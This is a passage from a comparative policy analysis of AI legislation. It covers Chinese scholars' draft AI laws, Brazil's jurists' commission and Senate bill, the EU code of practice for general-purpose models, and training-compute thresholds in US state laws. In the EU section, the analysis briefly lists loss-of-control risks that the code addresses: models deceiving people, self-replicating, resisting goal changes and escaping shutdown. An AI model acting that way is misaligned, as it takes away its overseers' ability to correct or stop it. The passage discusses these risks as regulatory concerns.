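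Under this arrangement, a critical system can already be in use when its stricter duties begin. That is acceptable for harms that officials can notice and correct, but much less so for a severe harm that happens soon after release. The negative list avoids this delay, but companies that update their models often could need another review of up to 55 days for each improvement that changes the risk.

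The Scholars' Draft also has large exclusions. Article 95 exempts scientific research on AI and all "free and open-source AI". Developers such as DeepSeek publish the weights of their strongest models, so if open weights count as open source, the law would not cover some of China's most capable systems. The drafters seem not to have settled this point. Article 90 separately exempts open-source foundation models from shared liability for what others build on them, which would hardly be necessary if Article 95 already excluded those models from the law.

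### Grading by capability, cognition and task

Sun argues that risk comes from a mismatch between a machine's capability, its "cognitive maturity" and its task, rather than from how powerful the machine is. The Zhejiang draft grades all three. Capability has four levels, from assisting a person to acting autonomously. Cognitive maturity also has four, based on factors such as accuracy, recognition of abnormal inputs, and how readily a human can take over. Tasks have three levels of impact. The draft presumes that a task is high-impact if it affects matters such as life, liberty, major property, employment, policing or public safety, or if it could significantly affect large numbers of people. It also bans some applications whatever the task.

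A company would assess whether a particular version of a system was fit for its use and setting, and reassess it when any of these changed. Sun gives the example of a system that can operate continuously but cannot reliably detect when something has gone wrong. A fixed category would not show whether it was fit for a task on which someone's safety depended. He would move a poorly performing system to simpler work instead of scrapping it.

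His argument is a reasonable objection to a list of product types, but it works less well for a general-purpose model, because its developer does not know most of the tasks people will give it. The Scholars' Draft at least treats such a model as critical once it is large enough. Sun told 红星新闻 that the problems most in need of further work were how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how the result should affect liability.

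Companies had a part in the draft's design. *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), an article in the business publication Caixin, reports scholars' view that the draft responds to complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and the burden on small firms. A permit system would add to the procedures before launch.

### One AI office or many regulators

The Model Law's National AI Office would be responsible for both developing and managing AI (Article 12). It would write the rules, issue permits, monitor risks, prepare for emergencies and investigate violations. Wang and colleagues describe a single authority that would coordinate regulation and so keep it from fragmenting. But an office responsible for developing the industry has a reason to grant permits, and version 1.0 does not separate the two jobs.

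Zhang's group left supervision with existing departments, each within its own field, and added a national mechanism to coordinate them (Articles 58 and 59). The government would not have to create an agency or take powers from ministries. But this arrangement could leave no department clearly in charge of a foundation model used in every field, unless the coordinating body assigned one.

### Foundation models and "general AI"

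In version 1.0, developers of foundation models had special duties whether or not their models were on the negative list (Article 43). They had to manage risks to national security and the public, set rules for companies that built on the model, and stop serving those that seriously broke the law. They also had to publish an annual social responsibility report and set up an independent body, with mostly external members, to supervise development. Version 1.0 gave this body no power to stop a project and did not require it to report to the Office.

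Only the Scholars' Draft has an article on what its English translation calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). Article 77 would require developers to use "value alignment" and other technical means to make such AI safe and trustworthy, assess it regularly according to its risks and capabilities, and report the results to the authorities.

The scope of Article 77 depends on the term 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The draft defines it as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in multiple fields, a definition that today's leading chatbots arguably meet. The translator preferred "general AI" for this reason, although "AGI" remains in the article's heading. The article would impose a safety duty on every major developer under the broad reading, but it might apply to nobody for some time if it covers only machines comparable to human minds. Its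 placement in a chapter on special uses, next to news, medicine and social media bots, does not settle which reading is correct.

### Human control and incidents

Both early drafts require human control, most strictly for systems they treat as dangerous. Providers on the CASS negative list would have to ensure that people could intervene and take over at any time while a system ran automatically (Article 50). The Scholars' Draft requires that users be able to supervise critical AI effectively (Article 55) and allows its developers and providers to interrupt operation in an emergency. It also lets a person reject a significant decision made by AI alone and have it made again with human participation.

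Zhejiang's version 2.0 applies the idea to agents. *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* (杨, 2026), a Cover News report, gives its main terms. Users must be able to set an agent's task, permissions and time limit, and the agent may not widen them by reinterpreting the task. An agent would need human confirmation or preset limits to transfer money, publish content, delete important data or control devices if the consequences could be serious or hard to reverse. Users could pause the task or withdraw permission, and the companies involved would then have to block further steps and pass the necessary information to the others in the chain.

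Li Wenlong, who drafted these rules, explained them using the example of a takeaway order. If a user asks an agent only to compare two restaurants, it may not order from either. If the user stops the task before payment, the service must not complete it, but stopping later does not cancel a valid order. Each company has to act within the part of the process it controls. Because this rule depends on some company still being in control, it suits errands better than cases where a model has escaped its operator.

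The Model Law has the more developed procedure for incidents (Article 34). A provider must act at once and report to the authority. It must also inform the developer, and it must tell its users unless it has effectively prevented the harm. If the developer finds that the fault arose in development, it must warn every other provider and suspend or withdraw the product until it has solved the problem. This works like a product recall, which suits a technology in which many services share one model.

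The Scholars' Draft requires developers and providers to report major incidents promptly, and to report any security incident involving critical AI (Articles 43 and 56). It leaves the procedure to the State Council's departments. Neither text sets a deadline in hours or days.

### From the 2023 plan to the November 2026 pledge

The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law among the bills it would send to the legislature's Standing Committee. The Standing Committee's own 2024 plan was less definite, mentioning only projects on the "healthy development" of AI, for preparatory deliberation. In August 2024, the Ministry of Science and Technology confirmed that the law was on the State Council's agenda, but the State Council's 2025 plan no longer listed it.

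On 28 October 2025 the Standing Committee then added an AI article to the existing Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (金, 2026) gives the text of the new Article 20. Under it, the state supports basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, builds up training data and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision, and promotes the use of AI.

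The comprehensive law returned to the agenda on 11 May 2026. The Legal Daily (法治日报) interview *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) quotes that day's plans from the State Council and the Standing Committee. The State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation on the healthy development of AI, along with separate rules for data, computing power, algorithms, supply chains and important uses. The Standing Committee told the bodies concerned to get on with research and drafting but would schedule a review only as circumstances allowed. On 3 November, the news site ifeng reported, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

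None of these announcements commits the government to a negative list, a national AI office or special duties for foundation models. The timing suggests that official plans prompt scholars to write. The CASS team published after the 2023 plan, and the Zhejiang team began work in the spring of 2026, around the time of the new plans. Cases in which a draft moved officials to act are harder to find.

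### Binding rules beside the drafts

Article 20 assigns every action to the state and places no duty on developers. The Model Law and the Scholars' Draft both have articles on the same subjects (computing infrastructure, data and risk monitoring), but these are common themes of Chinese AI policy. Article 20 shares no distinctive phrase, number or mechanism with either draft, so its wording does not establish a link to them.

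The Model Law's registration requirement seems to borrow from existing regulation. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, already required providers of certain recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI to register. Its generative AI rules took effect on 15 August 2023, the same day the CASS team released version 1.0. By August 2024 the regulator's register had more than 2,500 entries, according to Wang and colleagues. The Model Law's registration article refers to this algorithm filing, and would extend the existing system to most other AI and give it a basis in statute.

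The Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV's news service (央视新闻), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explains that the opinion makes liability depend on fault and protects open-source developers. The Scholars' Draft also favours open source, but it presumes that providers of critical AI were at fault unless they prove otherwise. Shen says open-source developers are protected because they work for free and cannot control what others do later, an argument that judges could have reached without reading any draft.

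Local legislatures have written more detailed rules. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state news magazine Liaowang (瞭望), traces them to Shenzhen and Shanghai, which passed the first AI industry regulations in 2022. These regulations required prior assessment and risk warnings for high-risk uses, and disclosure followed by control for the rest. Both cities graded supervision according to risk before any of the three teams published, so a resemblance between the scholars' drafts and newer local rules may come from their regulations.

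At least eight more provinces and cities were preparing AI regulations by October 2026, among them Jiangsu, Guangdong, Nanjing and Hangzhou. These texts still put industry first, but they bring together existing duties on safety assessment, ethics review, registration and labelling. Nanjing and Hangzhou would allow limited trials of new technology with uncertain risks, much as both early scholars' drafts proposed. Jiangsu would require providers to explain, on request, algorithmic decisions in fields such as health care, finance and justice. The Model Law and the Scholars' Draft contain similar rights to an explanation. But the 2021 personal-information law had already given people such a right for automated decisions with a major effect on them, and all three texts may have drawn on it.

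Hangzhou offers the best evidence of contact between the scholars and officials. While working on its draft, the Zhejiang team also researched two of the city's planned regulations, one of them on the AI industry. Dong Yulan, an official of the city's development and reform commission, told 瞭望 that the level of supervision should depend on the use, the system's degree of intelligence and a prior risk assessment, and should be adjusted over time. This is close to Sun's scheme, which is based on capability, cognition and task.

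The scholars may have advised the city's officials, learned from them, or both. Dong's commission wrote the city's draft and had published it by early August, about seven weeks before the university released its own. A local newspaper article, *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见* (黄, 2026), highlights new provisions in the city's draft that mostly concern industry: a chapter on open source, support for one-person companies, and measures to promote the production, allocation and use of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge.

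### One comprehensive law, or sector rules first

Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the CASS Institute of Law, argues against hurrying to pass a national AI law. The Model Law also comes from his institution, so CASS has no single position. In 法治日报, he gives three reasons for regulating particular fields first. Short, quickly made rules have already dealt with real problems, including the misuse of facial recognition. AI is so varied that a law covering all of it could end up as little more than general principles. Court cases and local experiments can also provide the experience that a national law needs. He would wait until legislators understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how well existing rules work.

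The Model Law partly supports his second point, because it left a future office to decide what its most important instrument would contain. But a foundation model serves every sector, and rules for hospitals or banks apply to it only after its release. Zhi could answer that the 2023 generative AI rules already apply across sectors, but those are departmental rules. He wants to put registration, transparency and safety assessment into higher-level law at a suitable time, to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce.

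Supporters of a national law also argue that some questions are beyond the powers of ministries and cities. The experts and local officials whom 瞭望 interviewed mentioned responsibility for harm, citizens' rights and matters that cross regional boundaries. Zhang Linghan, whose group wrote the Scholars' Draft, told the magazine that local laws were serving as trials for national ones. Sun thinks China is ready to move from scattered rules to a comprehensive law, and that the main thing missing is a principle to unify it. A comprehensive law could also reduce companies' cost of complying with many overlapping regimes, but only if it replaced some of them.

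Wang and colleagues recommend legislating in stages, starting with guidance from courts and agencies, local pilots, and narrow laws for urgent problems while a comprehensive law is developed. They contributed to the Model Law, so this is a notable concession to Zhi's side. In its May 2026 plan, the State Council likewise promised both a comprehensive law and faster work on particular fields.

In the same Legal Daily interview, Dai Xin, a vice dean of Peking University's law school, proposed a more modest national law. It would name the values that everyone in the industry must respect and specify which body decides each question and by what procedure. Such a law could pass without agreement on permits, but someone would still have to decide later whether the most capable models need them.

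## Drafting commissioned by parliaments and regulators in Brazil and the European Union

In Brazil and the European Union, the institutions responsible for the rules asked experts to draft them, whereas the Chinese scholars had no assurance that legislators would read their drafts. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models now affects how the largest AI companies comply with European law, while the bill that Brazil's jurists drafted has been waiting in the lower house since March 2025.

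### Brazil's commission of jurists

By early 2022 Brazil's Congress had three AI bills before it. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had approved one of them, Bill 21/2020, in 2021. According to CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, that bill drew heavy criticism for giving little weight to public input. On 17 February 2022 the president of the Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a commission to write a single text replacing all three.

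Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission. The law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member responsible for the report and draft. The members heard more than 50 specialists in April and May and received over a hundred written submissions. They then split into five groups, each of which drafted its own chapters. *Brazil's New AI Bill*, a note by the consultancy Access Partnership, puts the work at nearly 240 days and the report at more than 900 pages. The draft law had just over 40 articles.

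The commission approved the draft on 1 December 2022 in a 49-minute session. The official transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), records nobody asking to speak before the vote. Mendes said afterwards that there had been no dissent, and Cueva thought the text perhaps reflected the members' average opinion. The transcript shows little of what the members had argued about earlier, except whether government bodies, which received one article, needed their own chapter.

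Mendes described three pillars of the proposed law. First, anyone affected by an AI system would have rights against the companies that supplied or used it, including an explanation of its decisions and a way to contest them. Second, the law would grade systems by risk, banning a few and listing others as high-risk. Third, companies would have to govern their systems properly, which for high-risk systems would mean keeping documentation and automatic logs, testing reliability, managing data to prevent discrimination, and making results explainable.

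This design regulates uses of AI, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and has no category for an unusually capable model. A provider of a general-purpose system only had to include the system's intended uses in a risk assessment. The commission of jurists voted on its final text the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, just before general-purpose models became the main subject of AI policy.

### From the jurists' draft to the Senate's text

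Pacheco introduced the draft as Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023. The law school IDP's announcement, *Bill is presented to regulate Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, calls the bill the result of the commission's work. That August, the Senate created a temporary committee to examine it along with the other AI bills, according to the report by the committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes.

On 27 November 2023, Senator Marcos Pontes proposed replacing the jurists' text with one that deleted the rights of affected people and classified risk partly by probability, according to the law firm Campos Thomaz's *Amendment* (2023). Gomes kept a chapter on rights but rewrote much else. The committee unanimously approved the seventh version of his report on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate passed the bill five days later. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para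 a Câmara* reports that the Senate did not record individual votes and that three senators spoke against the bill.

The most detailed account of the changes is by Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*. They conclude that the bill's core survived. They work for Data Privacy Brasil, a research group whose co-director, Bruno Bioni, sat on the commission and which campaigned for the bill, so they had reason to present the result as a success. A comparison with the bill as introduced, available in English as AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), supports them on the structure but shows that several provisions lost force:

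| Provision | Jurists' draft and original bill | Senate text, December 2024 | Known pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Three banned practices and 14 high-risk uses | Kept, with more bans but narrower descriptions of some high-risk uses | Pressure to loosen the test for adding high-risk uses, which failed |
| Initial risk assessment | Mandatory for every system | Weakened: mandatory only for generative and general-purpose systems | No group identified |
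| Rights of affected people | Six rights at every risk level | Weakened: explanation, challenge and human review only for high-risk systems | Pontes sought to delete the rights |
| Impact assessment | Mandatory for high-risk systems, with reports going to a regulator | Kept, but later rules decide when a regulator receives the report | No group identified |
| Incident notification | Mandatory for serious incidents | Kept | None identified |
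| Liability | Strict for high-risk systems, presumed fault for others | Removed as a separate system; existing civil and consumer law applies | No group identified |
| Regulator | One authority chosen by the executive | Changed: the data protection authority coordinates sector regulators | Businesses in several industries |

Under the original bill's initial assessment, a provider that decided its system was not high-risk had to keep a record of its reasoning, and the regulator could overrule the decision. According to DataGuidance, a service that tracks privacy and technology law, the committee's final text made the assessment good practice rather than a requirement, except for generative and general-purpose systems. Providers of other systems can therefore skip it, leaving the regulator no record to check. The exception shows that senators were responding to developments the jurists could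 not have seen in 2022.

The jurists' draft also gave companies 15 days to explain a decision, extendable once by another 15 days. The Senate text requires an explanation within a reasonable time and lets the regulator set the deadline.

The Senate's bill still covers liability, which Zanatta and Rielli list among the provisions that the Senate maintained, but it drops the jurists' proposal to let victims of high-risk systems win compensation without proving fault. The jurists had left the strict liability in Brazil's consumer code untouched, so consumers lose less from the change than others, such as a job applicant whom a company's screening software wrongly rejects.

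Companies' interest in the choice of regulator is better documented. Mendes told the commission that somebody had to receive the impact reports, update the high-risk list and monitor compliance. The draft let the executive choose that authority. Covington's *Key vote expected on Brazil's artificial intelligence legal framework* (2024) describes the bill as of June 2024, which proposed a system of several agencies but still let the executive choose the main one. The December text named the data protection authority as coordinator, alongside the central bank and the regulators of telecommunications, aviation and health products. Businesses had pressed for their existing regulators to have a role because they did not want a new agency with concentrated power.

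Elsewhere the Senate made the bill stricter. It banned autonomous weapons and systems that predict crimes from a person's traits or past behaviour, which the jurists had only classed as high-risk. But it loosened the rules on live facial recognition. The original bill allowed police to use it only if Congress first passed a separate law and a judge authorised each use. The Senate wrote the permitted uses into the bill itself and added the recapture of escaped defendants.

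The jurists listed credit scoring as high-risk, but it is not among the uses that Zanatta and Rielli describe. The banking federation, Febraban, supported the bill when Gomes presented his final report. Banks may have asked for the omission, but Febraban's support for the whole bill does not prove it.

### What senators added and then removed

Some of the hardest disputes concerned subjects the jurists had left out. Juliano Maranhão, one of the jurists, had said at the last session that the commission concentrated on relations between AI companies and the people their systems affect. It had set aside the impact on jobs and the environment for later debate.

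During 2024 the bill gained measures on mass layoffs and a right for workers to take part in impact assessments. Gomes removed both on 28 November at the request of the National Confederation of Industries (CNI), and unions opposed the cuts. The final text only directs regulators to work with the Ministry of Labour on guidelines, for example on reducing job losses and training workers. DataGuidance's *Brazil* records that other changes made the same day excluded scientific work, testing and system development from the bill, and dropped the scale of a system's use from the criteria for classifying it as high-risk.

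A week later the committee took social media algorithms off the high-risk list, where senators had put them. It also removed two grounds for adding new high-risk uses: threats to the democratic process and threats to "information integrity" (the public's access to reliable information). A new article left the regulation of online content, including AI that moderates or recommends posts, to a separate law. Gomes said removing these two grounds protected freedom of expression. An investigation by the Brazilian news outlet Núcleo, available in English on the Pulitzer Center's website, found that private-sector lobbying had driven several revisions of the bill and that freedom of expression had become one of the points in dispute.

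The same version dropped a requirement that developers of generative AI, before selling a system, identify, analyse and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, information integrity, freedom of expression and access to information. This requirement was the bill's closest equivalent to the safety duties in California's SB 53 or the EU code, although it did not mention weapons or loss of control.

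On copyright, the jurists had proposed a right to mine data to encourage innovation. The Senate text instead requires developers to publish a summary of the protected works they used, lets authors object, and makes companies pay for training on protected content. Artists including Chico Buarque and Fernanda Torres wrote to the senators in support of such rules. Senator Marcos Rogério tried to delete these rules and the remaining protections for workers, but Gomes refused.

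Industry therefore won its clearest victories against provisions that senators had added, while the jurists' own structure lasted for two years. The commission's hearings may have helped it last, since the jurists had already heard companies argue in 2022 for a law of general principles without risk tiers, and had rejected that approach. But no named group can be linked to the less prominent losses in the table, including strict liability, so it remains uncertain how much lobbying influenced the core of the bill.

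### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to the Senado Federal's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. The Chamber had not voted by 9 June 2026, when its president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. The deputy in charge of the bill, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report. Motta also cited a blocked voting agenda and the need to reach an understanding with the Senate, which would have to consider any amendments (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*).

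In July the Chamber's leaders postponed the vote until after that year's elections, while AI companies had to adapt to the electoral court's campaign requirements, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The bill had not moved by 23 November. Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, blamed a group of deputies aligned with the technology platforms. He says they plan to delay the bill as long as they can and then move its main subjects, risk classification and copyright, into later regulation.

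Leitão is a columnist, and most of his evidence concerns a different bill, on competition in digital markets. Trade associations had distributed letters against that bill, and a deputy had celebrated its removal from the agenda. The same deputies may well be delaying the AI bill too, but Motta's procedural reasons and an election year could also explain much of the wait. Because the Senate had appointed the commission that wrote the draft, the draft had a powerful sponsor there. The Chamber had no particular reason to support it, and the draft was meant to replace the Chamber's own bill.

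### A code to complete the EU's AI Act

The European Union commissioned its experts after passing the AI Act. During the negotiations, the governments of member states in particular had been reluctant to put duties on developers of frontier models, according to CSIS. The final text requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If a model has "systemic risk", which in most cases means it is above the 10^25 threshold, its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure against attack.

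The Act does not specify how thorough an evaluation must be or when a risk becomes unacceptable. Generative AI was too new for legislators to settle these details, so they left them to a code of practice that could be updated more easily as the technology changed. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, opened the drafting on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. It appointed independent chairs for four working groups. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical measures to reduce risk, and Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, led the group on identifying and assessing risks.

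The chairs published their first draft after about six weeks, on 14 November, and two more in December 2024 and March 2025. Participants sent comments on each version, and the companies that build the models met the chairs in separate workshops. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties took effect.

Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk. This chapter turns the Act's phrase about assessing and reducing risks into a procedure. A company identifies the risks its model could pose, analyses each one, and compares the result with limits it set in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going further. The company also sends the AI Office a report on the model before release,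 brings in outside evaluators in many cases, and reports incidents by deadlines that depend on their severity.

The code adds less where European law was already detailed. It mentions whistleblower protection only in basic examples of a "healthy risk culture", but CSIS notes that the Act falls under an existing EU directive that protects whistleblowers.

### Legal effect, signatories and enforcement

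Signing the code is voluntary. Under the Act, a provider may rely on an approved code to show that it meets its duties until official technical standards replace the code. A provider that does not sign has the same duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Signing makes compliance more predictable but does not give a company immunity if it breaks the Act.

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate on 1 August 2025. By then about two dozen companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer had signed.

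The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the Act, the Commission's power to enforce them and fine providers began a year later, in August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has told signatories that it will focus on whether they follow the code, which gives the code more practical force than the word "voluntary" suggests.

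### The list of risks

Companies have to test for the risks that count as systemic. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models and can spread widely through the European market, affecting public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The preamble's examples include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination, models that copy themselves or train other models, and difficulty controlling a model that does not follow human intent.

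The first draft of the code turned this into six types of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- the use of models to automate AI research
- persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

By the third draft, the list of risks that every signatory would have to assess had shrunk to four types. Automated research was no longer a separate type, and discrimination had moved to a second list of risks that a company could consider. Civil society groups objected to the demotion of fundamental rights. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters were narrowing what legislators had agreed.

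The final code kept weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as the four compulsory risks. It partly addressed the protests by requiring signatories to look for other systemic risks across all five areas of harm in the Act, including fundamental rights. But a signatory has to fully assess a risk of discrimination only if it finds that the risk is systemic for the model in question.

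Loss of control stayed on the compulsory list from the first draft to the last. The final text defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, resistance to goal changes, and a model creating or improving other AI systems without human involvement. Automated research thus returned as one of these causes. This part of the list has a clear basis in the Act's preamble, so anyone who thinks it speculative disagrees with the legislators as well as the experts.

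### How far the experts' mandate went

The companies had a better case on external evaluation. CSIS reports that the Act lets providers test their models internally or externally, while the code requires external evaluators unless the model is similar enough to one already found safe or the company cannot find qualified people. Industry argued that this exceeded the law. Bengio replied that companies should not "grade their own homework", which is a good reason to have such a rule but does not show that the Act authorised it. The drafters' legal defence is that signing the code is voluntary. That defence is weaker if the AI Office expects companies that don't sign to match the code anyway, because they then gain little by staying out.

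Those who protested over fundamental rights had the opposite concern, that unelected experts had asked for less than the law required. A parliament that leaves the terms of its law open invites both complaints. Brazil's commission avoided them because it wrote a proposal, and senators had to vote on whatever they kept. But the jurists could not defend their text once Gomes had it, while the European chairs controlled every draft until publication.

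The two arrangements also expose experts to lobbying at different times. In Brazil, companies and unions could wait for the commission to finish and then press the rapporteur. The rapporteur's successive versions make it possible to date each concession. In Europe, the companies that would have to follow the code commented on every draft, and the chairs needed them to sign it. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found that companies' published safety frameworks already matched much of the code's safety chapter. The experts may have adopted the industry's best existing practice, or the need for signatures may have kept them close to what companies were willing to do.

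A commission is most useful where a legislature has decided to act but does not yet know what to write. The Senate debated the bill drafted by Pacheco's jurists for two years and kept its structure. The European experts could go into more technical detail because the duties were already law when they began. The AI Office can also have the code revised without reopening the Act, so companies and civil society groups can contest the list of risks again as models change.

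## Deciding which developers and harms are covered

A frontier AI statute has to define which developers it covers and which harms they must guard against. Deciding which developers to cover is difficult because many duties begin before anyone has measured what the finished model can do. A developer may have to secure a model's weights during training, for example, or assess its risks before release.

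### Why drafters chose training computation

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that computation is the best available test at that stage. A developer has to estimate it in advance to budget for chips, whereas test results and user numbers come later. With a given training method, a company can't cut computation without weakening the model, though it might well be able to adjust its score on a particular benchmark. A cloud provider can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design. Cost also rises in proportion to computation. They estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold leaves out most universities and start-ups.

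Heim and Koessler acknowledge that computation is a crude measure of risk. More computation lowers a model's error on its training task, lower error tends to bring greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk, but none of these links is exact. They therefore want the threshold to be only an "initial filter". A developer whose model crosses it would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine most of the safeguards. European law already treats online platforms this way, since a platform with 45 million monthly users has to assess its risks but isn't presumed to be harmful.

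### Working out the total

For a standard "dense" language model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the usual estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

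Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure listed by the research group Epoch AI. This is well above the European threshold of 10^25 but less than half the American threshold of 10^26. A hypothetical dense model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and would cross both thresholds.

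Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these P should include only the active ones. If the hypothetical model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its training compute would fall to 1.2 × 10^25 operations. It would then be just above the European law's threshold but below the American ones.

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines on the AI Act, along with a second method based on hardware, in which a developer multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one example, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips at half their peak speed comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. A run of 10^26 would take roughly 150 times as long on the same chips.

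Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A company could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a run that slightly exceeded 10^25.

Deciding which computation to count is harder. Under the EU guidelines, developers must count the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples they discard. They may leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of any "parent" model whose outputs they used to teach the new one. California's definition, as the California Department of Technology sets it out, includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. It does not mention synthetic data, so a developer could reach different totals for the same model under the EU and California rules.

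### How 10^26 reached three state laws

President Biden's executive order, which brought the 10^26 figure into American policy, required companies to report on models above that threshold and set a much lower one, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note in *Beyond FLOPs* that both figures were meant to be temporary. They also found that neither American nor European regulators had explained why they chose their particular numbers. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but California legislators had already used 10^26 in SB 1047.

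According to CSIS, the order was also a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were working on their frontier AI chapter at about the same time. They settled on a lower threshold, 10^25. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains another threshold, 10^23, which helps identify which models are general-purpose and corresponds to a typical model with a billion parameters.

SB 1047 covered a model only if it exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The cost test was the stricter of the two in 2024, when $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations at Heim and Koessler's prices. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so the same $100 million would have bought about twice as much by 2026. A fixed dollar threshold therefore exempts larger and larger models as hardware gets cheaper.

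SB 53 replaced the test based on a model's cost with one based on the developer's revenue. An earlier version set the revenue threshold for the heavier duties at $100 million a year, and the September 2025 amendments raised it to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes two tiers of duties. Every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations has basic reporting duties and must respect whistleblower protections, while those with revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish a safety framework. Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts, but it measures sales rather than resources, so a start-up with billions from investors and no product would have only the lighter duties.

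New York adopted both figures in its 2026 amendment and Illinois did so in SB 315, as Davis Wright Tremaine reports. The main tests, including those that failed, compare as follows:

| Text | Who or what it covers | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Rescinded January 2025 | Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn |
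| EU AI Act (2024) | Models above 10^25, or designated by the Commission | In force | CSIS |
| SB 1047, California | Models above 10^26 that cost over $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
| RAISE Act, New York, June 2025 version | Models above 10^26 that cost over $100 million, and some models distilled from them | Replaced March 2026 | Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn |
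| House Bill 4668, Michigan | Models that cost over $5 million, from developers spending over $100 million a year | At an early stage in June 2026 | CSIS |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Models above 10^26, with heavier duties for developers with revenue over $500 million | Enacted | Davis Wright Tremaine |

For these enacted numbers, state legislators kept a provisional figure from a federal order that is no longer in effect. None came from a model statute, and the drafts by the Center for AI Policy and Dean Ball had used other figures. The federal figure's familiarity probably helped, since companies had already planned around it and a sponsor didn't have to defend a new number.

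### Distilled models and Michigan's spending tests

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student can approach the teacher's ability with far less computation, so it may fall well below any threshold based on its own training. To address this, the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a covered model, if the distillation cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks legislators probably added the clause because of DeepSeek-R1, the low-cost Chinese model that unsettled the industry in January 2025.

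New York's distillation clause may not have covered R1, the model it was aimed at. CSIS calls R1 a distilled model, but Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats it as a version of DeepSeek-V3 with further training. The clause also would not cover models made cheaply by other techniques. The 2026 amendment replaced the whole definition with California's, which had no such clause. That is a simpler explanation for the clause's removal than CSIS's suggestion that legislators dropped it because they understood this limitation. An Arizona proposal, House Bill 4098, used the same distillation, cost and computation tests as New York's original version.

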